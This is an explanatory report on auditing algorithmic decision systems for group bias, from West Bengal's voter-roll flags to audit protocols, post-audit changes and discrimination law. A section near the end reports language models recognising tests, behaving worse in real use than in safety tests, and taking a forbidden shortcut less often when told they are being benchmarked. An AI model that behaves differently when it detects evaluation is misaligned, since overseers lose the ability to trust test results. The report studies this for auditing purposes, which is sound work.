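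### What the appeals can and can't show

Voters whom the officers deleted can appeal to special tribunals. By 7 August 2026, the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals, putting or keeping the voter on the roll in 75,443 (91%) and excluding the voter in 7,339. Another 3,727,838 appeals (98% of all appeals) were still pending, according to official figures that Chatterjee reported in *West Bengal SIR*.

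The appeals have moved slowly since then. In September the Commission told the Supreme Court that 3.718 million were pending, as The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026) reports. At a hearing on 23 November, the petitioners' lawyer said that the tribunals had decided about 100,000 appeals, ordering inclusion in about 93% of them, according to Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*. The lawyer's figures are not official.

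The tribunals have heard only a small part of the caseload, and nothing suggests that they chose it at random. Sheikh, for example, got an early hearing because he went to the Supreme Court before the election. Because of this selective labels problem, the 91% and 93% figures can't be taken as the share of all deletions that were mistakes. The published totals also don't give success rates by religion, so they can't show whether error rates differed between religious groups.

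It was also unclear for months who had filed the 3.8 million appeals. The best available figures are 2.2 million appeals by excluded voters and 1.6 million against inclusion. They come from the Commission's September affidavit, as Jain (2026) reports in *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*, and the Supreme Court was still using the 2.2 million figure in November. Chatterjee's article described all 3.8 million as appeals by excluded voters. Lawyers told the Supreme Court in August that about 80% were challenges to voters who were on the roll, according to Jain (2026) in *West Bengal SIR*. Hindustan Times' *81% pleas before Bengal post-SIR tribunals seek cuts, not inclusion* (2026) put the number of appeals by excluded voters at only about 700,000.

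If nearly all of those 2.2 million appeals came from people deleted at adjudication, about four in five of the people deleted at that stage have appealed. The final results would then be much more informative than appeals usually are, because few of the deleted voters would be missing. For now, though, the results may become less representative. Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR* that the Court ordered the tribunals in November to hear deleted voters first and to prioritize Kolkata because of its coming municipal elections. Ahamed says that the rolls are in Bengali everywhere except Kolkata, so appeals from the city may reveal little about names that the software converted from Bengali.

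The 1.6 million appeals against inclusion also affect the earlier comparison, since they challenge about half as many people as the officers restored. In October, the Commission said that officers of the state's Chief Electoral Officer had filed the appeals without bringing the matter to it (Roy, *West Bengal SIR appeals against voter inclusions filed by State CEO's office*). It also said that judicial officers had ruled in favour of the challenged voters and that these voters had been entitled to vote. The higher false positive rate for Muslims would be in doubt only if most of the appeals were against Muslims and most of those appeals succeeded.

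### The Commission's replies and the code audit

The Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that local registration officers signed each one "after application of mind". Officers gave the Reporters' Collective a different account. Two of them said they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over eight hours, they would have less than half a minute for each notice. A senior official in the state election office said it was nearly impossible to sort out the minor errors with so many notices. One booth-level officer thought half the people summoned in his booth need not have come.

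Subrata Gupta, whom the Commission appointed to observe the revision in West Bengal, admitted to The Wire that the error rate for unmapped voters was perhaps 15–20%. He denied that the Commission was profiling any community and said that hearings could correct spelling mismatches. Hearings and adjudication did later clear millions of people, but most of those who had to attend had only trivial faults in their records, and everyone still under adjudication on election day lost their vote. Gupta gave no error rate for logical discrepancies, which were far more numerous than unmapped voters.

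In September 2026 the Commission defended ECINet, its online platform for managing elections, by saying that only designated local officials could perform legal functions on the rolls (IANS, *ECI defends ECINet architecture, says statutory powers remain decentralised*, 2026). It also said that it provided only central cybersecurity and neither ran the platform day to day nor controlled access to it (Pandey, *EC Says ECINet Decentralised, Rejects Form 6 Questions*, 2026). This response addresses who makes the final decision, but not who wrote the rules that produced the flags or why those rules flagged so many more Muslims than Hindus.

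A month later, an audit of ECINet's code found an access restriction specific to West Bengal. The auditors could not establish when it was introduced or whether anyone had used it, according to Hindustan Times' *Audit finds Bengal-specific access curbs in ECINET code* (2026). Harshit Anand, a Supreme Court advocate, said that applying the restriction could conflict with the Court's directions.

The restriction is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that it does not control access, but if nobody ever activated the code, it would have had no effect on voters. It also concerns access to the platform, while the flags came from rules about names, ages and family links, so it does not explain the gap between Muslims and Hindus. The system's access logs would be the natural place to check whether officials in West Bengal were ever locked out.

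## What can outputs not show about the cause of a gap?

Outside analysts could measure how unevenly the flags were distributed in West Bengal, but they could not establish the cause. The conversion of Bengali names probably explains only part of the gap. Most output-only audits have this problem, because very different faults can produce the same errors.

### One gap with four possible causes

Suppose the invented election program gives each record a mismatch score from 0 to 100 and flags every record that scores 70 or more. It wrongly flags 2.3% of eligible majority speakers and 8.1% of eligible minority speakers. Any of the following could be the cause:

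- The program learned to compare names from examples that were nearly all in the majority language, so its scores for minority names are erratic.
- Other software converts names into Latin letters before the program compares them. It garbles minority names, which adds about six points to their scores.
- Minority names have more accepted spellings, so their scores naturally run six points higher. The engineers chose the threshold of 70 by looking at majority records.
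- Somebody added a rule that raises every minority speaker's score by six points.

The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Majority speakers average 50 if they are eligible and 80 if they are not, with a standard deviation of 10. The erratic scores have the same averages but a standard deviation of 14.3.

| Group | Eligible people wrongly flagged | Ineligible people missed | Ineligible people missed if a higher threshold cuts wrong flags to 2.3% |
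|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% (no change needed) |
| Minority, scores six points higher | 8.1% | 5.5% | 15.9% |
| Minority, erratic scores | 8.1% | 24.2% | 46.0% |

An auditor can't tell the two minority rows apart from false positives alone, but can from false negatives, because erratic scores make the program miss more ineligible people and higher scores make it miss fewer. The other three causes can all produce identical scores, so an auditor needs other evidence to tell them apart.

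The auditor can check for a conversion fault by comparing names before and after conversion, or by submitting minority names that a speaker of the language has already written in Latin letters. They can check for a deliberate rule by submitting the same record with a different language on the form. If neither test changes the scores, the threshold is the most likely cause, though a rule might depend on something the auditor didn't think to change, such as the district.

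Each cause needs a different repair. If the scores are erratic, the office has to collect more minority names and retrain the program, because a higher threshold would make it miss nearly half of the ineligible minority speakers. If the threshold is the problem, the office can raise it to 76 for minority speakers without retraining the program. If the converter is faulty, the office has to fix the converter itself, since its garbled names may end up in other records too. If the cause is a deliberate rule, the office has to remove it, because a threshold of 76 would make the error rates look equal but leave the rule in force.

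### What scores and controlled tests can rule out

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used scores to locate the source of gaps in 133 models. The researchers tested the 117 models that read chest X-rays on data from two hospitals that recorded patients' race. They found no significant racial difference in ranking, meaning how reliably a model scores an image with a disease above one without it. But with the same threshold for all patients, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 percentage points, and in 54 at the other, typically by six.

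The pattern was the same when the researchers trained the image-processing part of the models on racially balanced data, so more images of minority patients would probably not have closed the gap. An auditor can't tell from the scores why one group's scores were higher, though differences between the patients could be the reason. The researchers also didn't test whether a separate threshold for each group would remove the gap.

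Another repair, making one shared threshold stricter, can reduce false positives for every group and still widen the ratio between groups, as in the UK police test. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) considers a system that flags people who match a profile on enough attributes. Raising the requirement from three matches to seven cut the false alert rate from 69.6% to 7.7% in the worst-affected group and from 16.9% to 0.1% in the least affected. The ratio between the two groups' rates rose from about 4 to 107.

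To show that training data is the cause, researchers can change it and repeat the test. *Subgroup Invariant Perturbation for Unbiased Pre-Trained Model Prediction* compares models that guess people's race from photographs. A model trained mostly on one racial group misclassified 0.04% of that group and 97.54% of another. A model trained on few members of the first group misclassified 27.72% of the first group and 22.47% of the second. The two training sets may differ in other ways, but such a large change in error rates suggests that their racial make-up mattered.

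Controlled tests of outputs can also narrow down the cause. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly classed 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 mistakes involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed, and the test had no such items for some other groups. On matching sentences about different groups, the excess was only 3.6 points, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from particular words. The mistakes still affect people who use those words, but fixing them means teaching the model how those people use the words.

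### When the records fit two explanations

Sometimes no amount of past data can identify the cause of a gap. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) prove this with two scenarios that we can picture as two lenders. The first scores applicants on their financial activity and on something that reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. The second scores them only on wealth, which differs between the groups. Many people would call the first lender's method profiling and the second's ordinary lending.

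Suppose half the applicants belong to group A, of whom 88% repay, and half to group B, of whom 12% repay. The first lender's score is the sum of three parts: 1 for members of A or −1 for members of B, 1 for people who will repay or −1 for those who won't, and random noise. The lender sees the last two parts only as a single figure, the applicant's financial activity. Scores average 2 for people in group A who repay and 0 for those who don't, compared with 0 and −2 in group B.

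Hardt and his co-authors then give the second lender's applicants a spread of wealth that matches these scores exactly, and make the chance of repaying depend on wealth alone. With either lender, an applicant who scores 0 has a 50% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. Each combination of group, score and repayment is equally common with both lenders, so the two get identical results on every test of error rates, precision or calibration.

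The proof applies to records of past decisions. An auditor who can submit applications could vary only the language and check whether the score changes, which would expose the first lender.

Auditors who have only records often try to explain a gap by adjusting for other factors. In an example about a car insurer in *Explainable Fairness* (O'Neil, 2022), the auditor measures the racial gap, then adjusts for factors that seem legitimate, such as the car's value and the driver's credit score, and calls whatever remains an unexplained disparity. This is a sensible way to decide which gaps need investigating, but if the credit score is itself biased, adjusting for it hides part of the gap.

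More sophisticated methods still require such judgements. The method in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) finds the subgroups behind a gap, but the user has to supply a model of what causes what. The answers treated as correct may also be biased, and *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that purely observational data can't reveal this.

### Is output testing enough?

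Stephen Casper and 20 colleagues list five limits of output testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, answered each one in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe. She accepts three of the limits but doesn't consider them flaws.

AI systems accept far more inputs than anyone can test. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and miss unusual failures such as behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off. O'Neil replies that she uses all the historical data she can get, so she sees how the system treated real people. She is mostly right about error rates, since a very rare failure barely changes a rate. But historical records often lack true answers. She also gets her records from companies or through regulators, which many outside auditors cannot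 do.

Output testing also treats a system as a single unit, so an auditor can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. O'Neil answers that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. This makes sense for the people harmed, because a voter loses her vote whether the converter or the threshold caused the error. Such an audit helps less when the operator blames someone else for the mistakes, such as the clerks.

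The two sides disagree most about systems that pass tests of their outputs. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests and still reason in a biased way. O'Neil doesn't mind how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a battery of tests.

*How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, by Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, gives an invented example of a biased model with equal acceptance rates. A company is known for not hiring women, so only strong female candidates apply, and the company accepts men and women at equal rates. A model trained on these decisions learns to require stronger qualifications from women, but its acceptance rates show no gap. Comparing how often the model rejects good candidates of each sex would reveal the bias, so the problem is partly the choice of measure. However, the auditor would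 need an independent judgement of who was good, because the company's own decisions are biased.

Casper and colleagues note that methods for explaining a decision without access to the system's internals often misidentify its cause, and that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. O'Neil also distrusts explanations of algorithms, which she calls "almost always nonsense", and prefers to test for harm.

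Casper and colleagues also object that outputs show little about how to repair a system. Engineers can retrain it on the cases it got wrong, but the underlying fault may remain. O'Neil considers repairs a job for engineers, and points out that an auditor who also sold repairs would have an incentive to find problems. That is a good reason to separate the roles, but the election office still needs to know whether to collect more names or move the threshold. Someone with access to scores and logs has to work that out. The auditor can then check the repair by repeating the original test, with no deeper access than before.

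### Matching the access to the claim

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor states a claim, for example that two groups' false positive rates differ by no more than two percentage points, and asks what evidence could refute it. Testing a claim about outcomes, such as one about the ratios in New York's hiring law, may require only outputs and a realistic set of cases, but testing a claim about developers' intentions or practices requires evidence beyond these.

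The burden of proof also affects what auditors get to see. If the law presumes that a system complies, the company has a reason to release as little data as possible, whereas a company that must prove compliance has a reason to release enough data to do so.

This is the most useful of the three positions for error rates, but even full access to the system may not provide true answers and group labels, because they are usually not part of it. BSR, for example, saw Meta's internal data and still could not calculate error rates for Arabic and Hebrew posts.

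### What designers knew or meant

An auditor who knows the cause of a gap may still not know the intent behind it. An official might add the six-point rule out of hostility to the minority, or as an extra check because clerks had typed the old minority rolls badly, and the outputs would be the same either way. An accidental gap can also become a knowing one if managers learn about it and do nothing. No laboratory test could have shown that UK police chiefs already knew about the bias in their face recognition software when they reversed the higher threshold.

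Outputs can make an innocent explanation less likely. Suppose the auditor looks only at voters whose names match letter for letter on both rolls, and the program still flags minority speakers four times as often as other voters. Spelling differences can't explain that gap. Suppose also that the auditor had put the chance of deliberate targeting at 1%, and that this result is 20 times as likely with targeting as without it. The auditor should then raise the chance to about 17%. That is a good reason to ask for the rule files and internal emails, but an innocent explanation is still much more likely.

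To find out what designers knew or intended, investigators need evidence such as emails, meeting minutes, earlier test results and testimony, though courts have their own rules for inferring intent. Casper and colleagues note that internal evaluation reports can show how a developer responded to a problem it had found.

### Why reading the code is not enough

Suppose the election office publishes its program's code. The code flags any record whose score reaches a threshold, but it reads the threshold from a separate settings file. Two districts could run the same code with thresholds of 70 and 60, and someone reading the code would not know that, or which version of the rolls each district used. The auditors of India's ECINet platform faced a similar problem when they found an access restriction for West Bengal but could not tell whether anyone had used it.

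An auditor can tell even less from the code of a system that learns from data. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on how engineers train them. The same training procedure can also produce different models if the data or the random starting weights change.

Knowing how developers built a system can still suggest what to test. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. An auditor who knew this could have asked what kind of posts the weighting would promote. But the company's data scientists had to study posts to find that those with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

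Evidence from inside a model needs checking too. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests whether internal evidence from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, is useful in audit reports. One control pairs each case with internal evidence from the wrong case, which helps separate the value of the evidence from the effect of looking technical. The paper does not claim that access to a model's internals improves audits in general.

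An auditor needs records of what ran to connect code with real decisions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists logs, configuration and the prompts in use among the evidence available to an organisation that runs another company's model. The auditor can use these to rerun a sample of past cases on the same version with the same settings. If the results don't match the recorded flags, either the records are incomplete or the auditor has been reading the wrong code.

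### The least access each claim needs

| Claim | Least access to the system | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in flag rates exists | Records of outputs | Each person's group |
| A gap in error rates exists | Records of outputs | Groups and true answers for a representative sample |
| The gap is a certain size | Records of outputs | The same, with enough cases for a narrow margin of error |
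| A group signal causes part of the gap | Ability to submit inputs | Pairs of cases that differ only in that signal |
| The shared threshold causes it | Scores | Groups and true answers |
| The conversion step causes it | Conversion logs, or the ability to submit names already converted | Someone who reads the language |
| Too little training data causes it | Training data and the means to retrain the model | The same test before and after retraining |
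| Someone intended it | Internal documents or testimony | Evidence that the decision took effect |
| A particular repair is the right one | Whatever access established the cause | An estimate of the repair's effect on both kinds of error |
| The repair worked | Records of outputs from before and after | Groups, true answers and comparable cases |

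## Can a system pass an audit and behave differently afterwards?

An audit measures one version of a system on one set of cases. There are three reasons its results may not hold for the people the system is used on later.

A system may behave differently after an audit because its operator has updated it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on the site.

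The population may also change. Suppose the invented election program wrongly flags 2% of eligible minority speakers whose names have one usual spelling and 10% of those whose names have several. In the district the auditor tested, 10% of minority speakers have names with several spellings, so the group's false positive rate is 2.8%. In a district where 60% have such names, the same program has a false positive rate of 6.8% for the group.

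Finally, a provider that can tell auditors from ordinary users may treat them differently.

An auditor can account for updates and new populations by measuring again. This is less effective when a system treats audits differently from ordinary use, because the new measurement may be misleading in the same way as the old one.

### The audit as a game

Researchers often model an audit as a game. The auditor chooses the cases and a tolerance, such as a flag-rate gap of five percentage points. The provider supplies the system's answers, and the system passes if the gap in those answers is within the tolerance. The auditor wants the result to hold for the system people actually use, while the provider, in the worst case, only wants to pass. Most providers are probably more honest than that, and a guarantee that holds in the worst case also covers them.

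Godinot and colleagues measure an audit's vulnerability by the smallest number of false answers that could turn a fail into a pass. One changed answer moves one group's flag rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so it has the most effect in the smaller group:

false answers needed ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

Suppose an audit uses 400 cases, half from each group, and the true gap is one percentage point above the tolerance. Two false answers (0.01 × 200) would bring the measured gap down to the tolerance. If only 40 cases come from the minority, a single false answer could be enough. An audit with few minority cases is therefore easy to mislead as well as imprecise.

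An auditor can include check queries, which are cases whose ordinary answer the auditor already knows, for instance from submitting them to the public version of the service. If m of n answers are false, the auditor has k check queries, and each has a probability q of looking like any other case, then:

chance of detecting a false answer = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

With two false answers among 400 and a q of 80%, five check queries give a 2% chance of detection and 50 give 18%.

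### Hiding which cases count

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that makes false answers easier to detect:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases that represents the population.
2. The provider runs its system on all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits the provider to those answers.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the cases and fetches only those answers, using private information retrieval. This cryptographic technique lets someone read entries in a database without revealing which ones.
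4. The auditor calculates the gap in the sample and compares it with the tolerance.

The provider cannot find out which cases the auditor picked or change an answer after committing to it. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which helps protect the provider's trade secrets. To be confident of passing with false answers, a provider would have to spread them over the whole candidate set:

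false answers = (true gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the candidate set

The margin allows for chance variation in the auditor's sample. It is √(2 ln(4/δ)/n), where n is the size of the smaller group in the sample and δ is the provider's accepted risk of failing the audit.

The researchers calculated the effect for seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, assuming a provider needs to hide half its flag-rate gap. For race in the COMPAS data, the number of false answers rose from 39 among 1,389 cases in an ordinary audit to 156 among 2,778 with the protocol. The chance of detection with 50 check queries rose from 68% to 90%. The protocol helped least when the groups were defined by the language of social media posts. The smaller group made up only 8% of the cases and the gap was under one percentage point, so the chance of detection with 50 check queries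 rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The real improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The formula gives a number of false answers large enough to pass with the chosen probability, but fewer may be enough. In all seven cases the margin is larger than the tolerance, which makes the formula's target impossible to reach, so the researchers counted the answers needed to remove the gap entirely. An ordinary sampling calculation suggests that about 95 false answers would give an 80% chance of passing the COMPAS audit. The chance of detection would then be about 75%, still better than 68%.

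The cryptography requires little computation or data transfer. A 128 KiB database can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and fetching one takes about a millisecond and 8 KiB of data. With an 8 GiB database, it takes 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude the preparation. The provider also has to run its system on every candidate case, which could take far more computation if the system is a large language model.

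The protocol assumes that a regulator can make the provider take part, that the candidate cases resemble the real population, and that the check queries have reliable answers. The provider knows the candidate set, so it could still falsify its answers across the whole set. The digest commits the provider only to a set of answers, so it does not prove that the provider will use the same system to make decisions after the audit.

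### How much can change after a pass?

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a flag-rate gap could grow if a company only had to keep its decisions the same on the audited cases. Even if the auditor chooses those cases as well as possible, the worst-case growth is at least:

(N − B) / size of the larger group

Here B is the number of audited cases and N is the number of people whose decisions could change in a way that widens the gap. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 members and the system flags half of each. Then N is 1,000: the 500 unflagged members of one group and the 500 flagged members of the other. After an audit of 200 cases, the gap could grow from zero to 80 percentage points. Limiting the growth to ten points would require auditing 900 cases, nearly half the population.

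The calculation assumes that a company can change any unaudited decision. In the researchers' tests with two common types of model, the gap grew less than calculated. Still, the result shows that an auditor needs some way to check or constrain the system itself, as well as seeing its answers to a sample of cases.

Banning all updates would keep a system as it was when audited, but it would also stop companies from fixing mistakes. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) work out which updates leave the audited gap unchanged. The company tells the auditor what type of model it wants to switch to, such as a neural network in place of a simple formula. The auditor estimates the current system's gap from a sample of its decisions, then looks for models of the new type that have the same gap, within a tolerance. These models are called the prospect class. The company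 can switch to any of them without changing the audited gap, even if the new model decides many individual cases differently.

If the company is choosing from a finite list of models, the number of cases that is enough to find a suitable one is roughly:

(18 / tolerance²) × ln(8 × number of models / accepted risk of error)

For 1,000 models, a tolerance of five points and a 5% risk, the audit requires about 86,000 cases. For a million models, it would require only about 136,000, but halving the tolerance quadruples the number. Each case must be labelled with the current system's decision, not the right answer, so an operator with good logs could supply the labels easily.

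Many types of model have infinitely many versions, because their settings can take any value. The number of cases an audit needs then depends on how flexible the type is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models of that type can sort in every possible way. Ajarra and Basu define the SP dimension, which ignores differences that don't affect how the two groups compare and is never larger than the VC dimension. For example, straight lines can divide three points in eight ways, but only five of these differ in how they treat the groups. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension. For types of model with an infinite VC dimension, no number of cases is enough.

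In tests, the researchers replaced a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). With 1,000 cases, their estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student records. They counted two gaps as equal if they were within half a point of each other, so 1,000 cases would not be enough to certify an update that precisely.

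This method cannot catch an update that the company doesn't announce. An update can also make the errors worse without changing flag rates, since error rates can differ greatly even when flag rates are equal, as in the North and East districts.

### Pooling evidence from several auditors

A hospital, an employer and a community group may each hold too few cases to audit a system alone, and privacy rules may stop them from sharing those cases. Biswas and colleagues describe a method in which each auditor queries the system separately and shares only four numbers: how many cases it submitted from each of two groups, and how many from each group the system flagged. The combined counts give the same difference in flag rates between the groups as a single audit of all the cases.

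Averaging the auditors' estimates would not work, because each auditor sees a different part of the population. In one simulation with 20 auditors and very uneven data, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 181 percentage points, and many got the direction of the gap wrong.

The researchers tested the method on two language models. Qwen2.5-7B labelled online comments as toxic or harmless, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted people's occupations from short biographies.

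| Model and label | Groups compared | Share given the label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, "toxic" | Comments mentioning Muslims / Christians | 43.6% / 20.8% |
| Qwen, "toxic" | Comments mentioning Jewish people / Christians | 39.8% / 20.8% |
| Qwen, "toxic" | Comments mentioning White / Black people | 53.7% / 47.6% |
| Llama, "nurse" | Women / men in health care | 30.0% / 2.8% |
| Llama, "physician" | Men / women in health care | 57.1% / 42.3% |
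| Llama, "teacher" | Women / men in education | 9.8% / 3.5% |

These gaps are large, but they are not error rates. More of the women in the biographies may really have been nurses, and more of the comments mentioning Muslims may really have been abusive.

A dishonest auditor could report invented counts to make a system look fair. In simulated audits of Llama with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones, the dishonest auditors got an unfair model past a five-point tolerance 97% of the time. The researchers' defence compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones and gives inconsistent reports less weight. For example, a report three standard deviations from the auditor's record gets a sixteenth of the weight of a fully consistent one. With this defence, the dishonest auditors succeeded 3% of the time, always on the model's smallest gap, which was just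 above the tolerance.

When the median of the auditors' rates was used instead, the dishonest auditors succeeded in 24% of cases. The median also gives little weight to honest auditors with unusual results, such as a group that works with a small language community. Comparing each auditor only with its own past results avoids this problem.

The simulations covered only dishonest auditors who kept adjusting their counts, and the defence would have less to detect if the false counts stayed consistent. Biswas and colleagues also assume that the provider answers auditors and ordinary users the same way, so pooling alone does not solve the problem of a provider that treats them differently.

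### Extending the guarantees to error rates

Most of these guarantees concern flag-rate gaps. To extend them to error-rate gaps, auditors would also need the true answer for each case, ideally from a source that the provider doesn't control. In a pooled audit, auditors would have to agree on what makes a flag correct and send separate counts for people who should and should not be flagged. Ajarra and Basu extend their approach to a system's overall error rate, but that rate can stay the same while one group's errors increase.

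Godinot and colleagues work out the mathematics for gaps in the share of true cases that a system finds, which are the same size as gaps in false negative rates. These rates cover only people whom the system should flag, so fewer false answers may be enough to hide a gap. Suppose an audit covers 20,000 voters, of whom 2,000 speak the minority language, and the system should flag the 5% of each group who are ineligible. Hiding ten percentage points of a gap would take at least 200 false answers for flag rates and at least 190 for false positive rates. For false negative rates, it could take only ten, because only 100 of the minority-language speakers are ineligible.

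### Can language models tell when they are being tested?

A language model may also behave differently in a test without any decision by its provider. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 746 transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones at recognising tests.

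Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. True and false descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

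Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which a line added to a coding task said that it was part of a benchmark. With that line, the share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's analysis of the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions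 an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

None of these studies measured bias between groups. If a model became equally cautious with everyone during a test, the test might still show the same gap between groups as real use. But if the model detected that it was being tested for bias, the test could miss a gap that exists in real use, so auditors should use realistic cases and check their results against live decisions.

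### Checking live decisions

Auditors have four practical ways to find out whether an audit result still holds.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real decisions | How the system treats the real population | The operator supplies the logs, which may be incomplete or wrong |
| Repeated audits | Effects of updates and population changes | They miss small changes and anything that happens between audits |
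| Version records | Whether the audited version made the live decisions | They show that something changed, not whether it matters |
| Comparing audit answers with live ones | Whether the provider treats auditors differently | A small sample can miss a difference that affects one group |

Logs are the most direct evidence, but an auditor should check them against the decisions people received, for example in letters or notices. Godinot and colleagues note that Facebook once gave researchers faulty data, which undermined published studies.

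Repeated audits need large samples to detect a change. The earlier example audit of 4,000 eligible voters had a standard error of 0.48 percentage points. The difference between two audits of that size has a standard error of about 0.68 points, so the gap would have to change by about 1.9 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Auditors who monitor a system continuously can use the sequential methods described earlier.

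To record which version of a program made each decision, the operator can store a digital fingerprint of the program with the decision. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the program, and it should also cover the settings, thresholds and prompts. The Election Commission altered its software during the revision in West Bengal, and fingerprints would let an auditor work out which version flagged which voters.

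To compare audit answers with live ones, the auditor can submit some of the same cases through an ordinary account. If 300 random cases all get the same answer, up to 1% of answers could still differ, by the rule of three. If the minority makes up a tenth of the cases and all the differences fall on it, its flag rate could be wrong by ten percentage points. The auditor should therefore compare at least 300 cases from the minority alone. The auditor also has to allow for answers that vary from one run to the next, as in paired tests.

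## When does an uneven error rate break discrimination law?

An uneven error rate breaks discrimination law only when it burdens a group the law protects and the operator either singled that group out or cannot justify the burden. The details differ between countries and are changing quickly in the United States.

### Two kinds of discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. If a programmer added six points to the mismatch score of everyone in an ethnic minority, that would be direct discrimination.

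Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification. The name check in West Bengal was a neutral rule that burdened some communities more than others.

Statistics can support either claim. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that measuring the gap between groups is a method, not a third kind of discrimination, so lawyers can also use the results as evidence of intent.

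The US doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). For certain jobs, the North Carolina company required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against it, because both requirements shut out Black applicants at a far higher rate than white applicants and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

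### What each side has to prove

*Griggs* interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law review article, sets out the order of proof:

1. The applicant identifies a specific practice that has a statistically significant impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
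3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would meet its needs with less impact.

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses software to transcribe recorded interviews and score the answers. Nearly all applicants with a particular accent belong to an ethnic minority. Trained interviewers also assess every applicant, and we treat their judgements as correct.

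| | Majority accent | Minority accent |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 100 |
| Selected | 500 (50%) | 70 (35%) |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 100 (20%) | 45 (45%) |
| Selected, with better transcription | 500 (50%) | 98 (49%) |
| Qualified applicants rejected, with better transcription | 100 (20%) | 22 (22%) |

The applicants can show an impact from the selection rates alone. The gap of 15 percentage points is 3.9 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. They also have to show that the software caused the gap. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim based on the racial make-up of a cannery's workforce because the workers had not shown which hiring practice was responsible. A paired test would help. If the same answers score lower when spoken in the minority accent, the applicants have identified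 both the practice and its effect.

Error rates matter most when the employer tries to justify the software. The employer may show that high scorers generally do well in the job, but the software rejects 45% of qualified minority applicants. That error rate suggests that the score partly measures how well the software handles an applicant's accent.

The last two rows are evidence of a less harmful alternative. With better transcription, the employer selects more qualified people and the gap nearly disappears. The employer could still object that the new system costs too much, since US courts take cost into account.

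Because the case starts with selection rates, a group would probably struggle to bring a claim if the software selects its members as often as other people but assesses them much less accurately.

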